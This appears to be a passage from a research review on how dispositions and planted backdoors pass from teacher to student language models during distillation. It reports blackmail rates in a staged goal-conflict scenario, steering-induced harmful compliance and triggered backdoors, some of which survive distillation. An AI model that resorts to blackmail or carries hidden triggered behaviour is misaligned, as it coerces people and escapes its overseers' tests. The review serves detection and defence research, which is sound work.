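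The student's prior made a large difference to a third trait, blackmail. Gemma 4 31B resorts to it almost every time in a staged scenario where its goals conflict with a company's. A Qwen student with no chat training before distillation almost never did so afterwards. In Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from Nvidia, distillation raised the rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from Nemotron's training data had no effect, but when Conmy kept those prompts and used answers from a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. Good examples also worked better than deletion for the questions about China.

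### How much of a trait passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's willingness to comply with harmful requests passes through harmless data. They weakened the teacher's refusals with a steering vector, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. If $C$ is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model complies with, the transfer ratio is

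$$\tau = \frac{C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{control student}}}{C_{\text{steered teacher}} - C_{\text{unsteered teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The strongest steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% of requests and the control student with 6%, so the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

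Llama-2-7B transferred less of the steered behaviour to its student. With the strongest steering, its ratio was 0.32, though 19% of the steered teacher's outputs were incoherent. At a milder setting, the teacher complied with 45% of requests and its student with 5%, for a ratio of 0.07. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training withstands small changes and fails only beyond a threshold.

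Because each student was a copy of its teacher's base model, these ratios don't measure transfer between families. They may also partly reflect differences visible in the teacher's answers. A teacher with weakened refusals might give fewer warnings even in harmless answers, and the researchers removed only repetitive or failed responses. They also did not test a random steering vector, so some of the students' compliance may come from steering the teacher in any direction at all.

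A similar ratio can be calculated for Tang and Yen's experiment by dividing the gap between the students by the gap between their teachers. With the Qwen3-32B teachers, the ratio is about 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for Granite, using the three-run averages. With the Mistral teachers, it is about 0.01 for Granite. The behaviours are too different to compare these figures closely with König and colleagues' ratios, but they show that a student from another family can take on a large share of a teacher's disposition.

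### Why number lists rarely cross

According to Anthropic's summary of the first subliminal-learning experiments, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues found a weak exception. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that loved cats. The Llama student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Qwen2.5-7B students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers. The Llama student had no control teacher, so part of its small rise might come from training on number lists, regardless of the teacher's preference.

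The steering-vector account predicts this contrast. For ten traits, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested whether adding a model's own vector for the trait helped it predict a biased teacher's text. The vector helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. A trait's side effects on unrelated tokens, such as numbers, are therefore largely specific to each model.

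Such side effects can hardly explain what Tang and Yen's students learned, since none shared a base model with its teacher. Number lists from Qwen2.5-7B had no effect even on Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. The disposition therefore probably passed to Granite through associations that many models share.

Shared associations can still be too faint for a person to notice. Tang and Yen consider the differences between their teachers' answers hard to recognise, but they did not ask readers to sort the answers by teacher. A further control for the leftover vocabulary would be a teacher trained to overuse words such as "hold", "outcome" and "alone" in sentences unrelated to harm. If its students also became more harm-avoiding, the words themselves could explain at least part of the transfer.

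## Behaviours whose trigger never appears in the distillation set

A disposition such as harm avoidance can subtly affect almost any answer, so it is hard to tell how a student picked it up. A backdoor is a clearer test because it is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a rare pattern, the trigger. On other inputs, the teacher answers much as a clean model would, so the distillation set may contain no example of the behaviour. If a student still shows it on triggered inputs, coincidence is unlikely, because an independently trained model would not be expected to react to an arbitrary string in the same way.

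Model owners sometimes plant such a rule themselves, as a watermark that helps them recognise stolen copies. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a small example to show how copying can lose it. A model receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner adds a rule that the answer is also "yes" when the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. With $R(x) = \max(0, x)$, the model's score is

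$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

and a positive score means "yes". On ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. When $x_2$ is −1, it equals $x_1$, which is positive.

A copy trained only on ordinary inputs learned nearly the same score as the original on those inputs, $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$. But at $x_2 = -1$ its score never rises above −0.04, so it answers "no". The copy had the same design as the original and could have represented the watermark, but nothing in its training favoured doing so.

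*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) exploits this loss by distilling a suspect image classifier on clean images to remove its backdoor. After distillation, the network's representations of triggered images no longer formed their own clusters and instead overlapped with those of clean images of the same class.

### Six backdoored language models

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, looked for the same loss in language models. Their teachers were six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each teacher into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using soft labels on a public set of everyday instructions. The table shows how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests.

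| Backdoor method | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| RLHF poisoning | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, three of them with about 20%, while every student complied with under 6%. The original model complied with about 1% of requests without any trigger, so not all of the students' compliance can be attributed to transfer. The trigger did not raise the student's rate in three of the six cases, and the largest rise was 3 percentage points, or nine requests out of 300. That rise is about two standard errors, and the largest of six results will often be that large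 by chance.

Some teachers had little triggered behaviour to pass on. For example, the trigger raised the MTBA teacher's rate by only 5.3 points. The last row is the most convincing, because the trigger raised that teacher's rate by more than 80 points and its student's by less than one. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of the triggers, whose words occurred in at most about 1% of the distillation instructions.

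### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusal

Another possible explanation is that the distillation was too weak to pass on any hidden property. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this by trying to pass on two properties through the same channels. They trained some teachers on benchmark questions and others to refuse ordinary requests whenever a trigger was present. The four students, Qwen3 and Gemma models the same size as their teacher or smaller, trained on 3,000 number lists or 3,000 answers to general questions, using sampled text or soft labels.

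The table shows averages over the students. The refusal figures also average over four triggers, to which the teachers responded 99.6% of the time.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | ARC-Challenge | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 72.7% | 2.2% |
| Number lists, sampled text | 29.4% | 75.1% | 2.1% |
| Number lists, soft labels | 28.2% | 74.7% | 9.9% |
| General answers, sampled text | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.3% |
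| General answers, soft labels | 31.1% | 75.2% | 31.0% |

Students trained on sampled text therefore acquired some of the teacher's benchmark performance but none of its backdoor. They refused 1.72% of triggered requests, compared with 2.19% before training.

The benchmark half of this contrast is weaker than it looks. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions with four options each. The untrained students scored close to chance, and the average gain from sampled number lists was about six questions. For the smallest student, Mansurov and colleagues also tested number lists from a control teacher without benchmark training, and the student scored only three questions lower than it did with the benchmark teacher's lists.

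ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, provides better evidence. The same student scored 56.3% after training on the benchmark teacher's number lists and 47.4% after training on the control teacher's. The Gemma students barely improved on this test, but their teacher scored slightly below the model it was made from, so there was no improvement to transfer. Most of these results come from single runs.

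### Why a rare rule leaves little to copy

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely each property affects the teacher's outputs. A broad property shifts them at many positions, and these small shifts add up over a large dataset, whereas a rare rule leaves them almost unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. If a backdoor had no effect on the distillation inputs, the backdoored teacher and its clean version would give identical labels and produce the same student, as the Jacobian argument for small networks also implies.

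Real backdoors slightly change a teacher's outputs even when the trigger is absent, which helps explain why soft labels transfer backdoors better than sampled text does. Suppose that planting the backdoor raises a teacher's chance of refusing an ordinary request from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A set of 3,000 sampled answers then has a 74% chance of containing no refusals, whereas soft labels include the teacher's probabilities and so show the tenfold rise on every request.

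But this leak only makes the student refuse slightly more often in general, without revealing the trigger. The students trained on soft labels for general answers still learned the condition, since they refused only about 4% of requests without the trigger. Shared starting weights may have helped. Excluding the one trigger whose parts are common in ordinary text, the Gemma student of the same size as the teacher refused 44% of triggered requests and the smaller one refused 22%. For Qwen, the figures were 15% and 8%. But the smaller students can't have shared the teacher's weights, so shared weights are at most part of the explanation.

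Broad traits can transfer without such leaks. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passes to students even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores text that the student wrote.

### Backdoors that survive

If this explanation is right, a backdoor should survive when ordinary inputs partly resemble its trigger. De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors survive better when parts of the trigger occur in ordinary data. In such cases, some students showed the planted behaviour on more than 60% of triggered inputs.

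These higher rates should also be compared with baselines. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests without any trigger, and with about 20% after distillation on mathematics. A Mistral student taught by a Llama 2 teacher complied with 20.7% of triggered requests and 21.1% of untriggered ones, so it had become less safe in general without learning the rule. But when the planted behaviour was answering in French, a Mistral student did so on 68.6% of triggered inputs and 3.3% of others, which shows that a conditional rule can transfer between model families.

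Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023), Hong, Zeng and colleagues distilled ten backdoored teachers that assigned CIFAR-10 images containing a trigger to a class the attacker chose. Students distilled on clean CIFAR-10 images put between 0% and 18% of triggered images in that class. Ordinary mistakes would account for about 3%, judging by the students' error rates.

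Hong and colleagues then replaced the clean photographs with synthetic images or patches cut from a single unrelated picture. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors now passed to the student with a success rate above 90%, although nobody had added a trigger to the images. The patches may contain patterns that resemble some triggers. Two of the methods also generate images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ. This may produce trigger-like images, because a clean student's outputs differ strongly from a backdoored teacher's on triggered images. A distillation set can therefore include a trigger's features without including the trigger itself.

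Dubiński and colleagues report the hardest case for the explanation. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then distilled them into students using soft labels on about 90,000 number lists, which contained neither names nor French. Three students answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rule also worked for female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

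Resemblance between the lists and the trigger can't explain this. But the model already represents female names as a category, unlike an arbitrary string, so a small change may be enough to attach a behaviour to them. In one run, a single steering vector made a teacher follow the rule. Such a change can also shift the model's predictions about numbers. The important factor is therefore how much the rule changes the teacher's outputs on the distillation inputs, which need not depend on how often the rule applies.

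The transfer was fragile. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which strengthens the signal. With sampled text, the student needed 50 times as many lists and ended at a rate of 8.5%. When LoRA of the same rank covered all layers instead of only the attention layers, the rate never exceeded 1%.

### The teacher's boundary or the student's own

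A few triggered prompts in the distillation set make transfer much easier, even if nobody supplies the planted answer. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced this to the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. When they replaced both sets of probabilities with a single average, the student behaved nearly the same on triggered and clean inputs.

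A student that responds to the trigger may still follow a different rule from its teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied a backdoor in which a rare string causes a fixed refusal. They measured how specific each model's response was:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger, and $C_j$ is the rate with the $j$th of six other strings of the same length. A selectivity $S$ of 1 means the model refuses only with the real trigger, and 0 means it refuses equally often with the trigger and the other strings. For example, Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at random positions refused 96% of the time with the trigger and 51% with the other strings, so $S$ was 0.45.

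In the main experiments, 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger. As a control, Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher, on human answers to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
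| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger was at the end, Llama students were far more selective than their teachers, but so were the students trained without a teacher, which had learned the boundary from the 150 examples. When the trigger was at random positions, the Llama and Gemma students needed the teacher to become selective.

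The Qwen student needed its teacher even with the trigger at the end, but it may not have copied the teacher's boundary. Training on the teacher's text alone raised selectivity to 0.40. The triggered examples were the same with or without a teacher, so the improvement came from the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that these answers are easier to fit than human ones, which leaves the student more capacity for the rare examples. If so, a clean control teacher might have helped just as much.

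The effect of the trigger's position also suggests that students learn when to refuse from the data. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time with the trigger at the end, but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Students trained without a teacher also refused mainly when the trigger was at the end.

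When the distillation set contained no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family.

### Reading a low transfer rate

That result seems to conflict with the 31% refusal rate that Mansurov and colleagues found with soft labels, but the two studies differed in scoring as well as in several aspects of training. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal sentence. Mansurov and colleagues' students had learned to refuse in different words. None of their answers contained that study's own refusal sentence word for word, even where a judge model classified 85.5% of them as refusals.

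The rate of triggered behaviour can also be low because training stopped early. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, distilled students from teachers that were safe except when triggered, and included a few triggered prompts in the distillation set. One student complied with almost no triggered harmful requests halfway through training, but with about 67% by the end. Its compliance with ordinary harmful requests stayed low throughout, so a standard safety test would have missed the change.

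A low rate of compliance with triggered requests shows, at best, that one known trigger has little effect on one student in the positions tested. A student that complies with none of 300 triggered requests could still have a true compliance rate of about 1%. A developer who suspects that a teacher has a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run this test. A low rate is also poor evidence about whether the student has acquired broad traits, which can pass through data that doesn't transmit a backdoor.

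The students in these language-model experiments also started without the backdoor. A student made by trimming the teacher's network may have the backdoor from the start. As in the linear case, distillation on inputs without the trigger would then do little to remove it.
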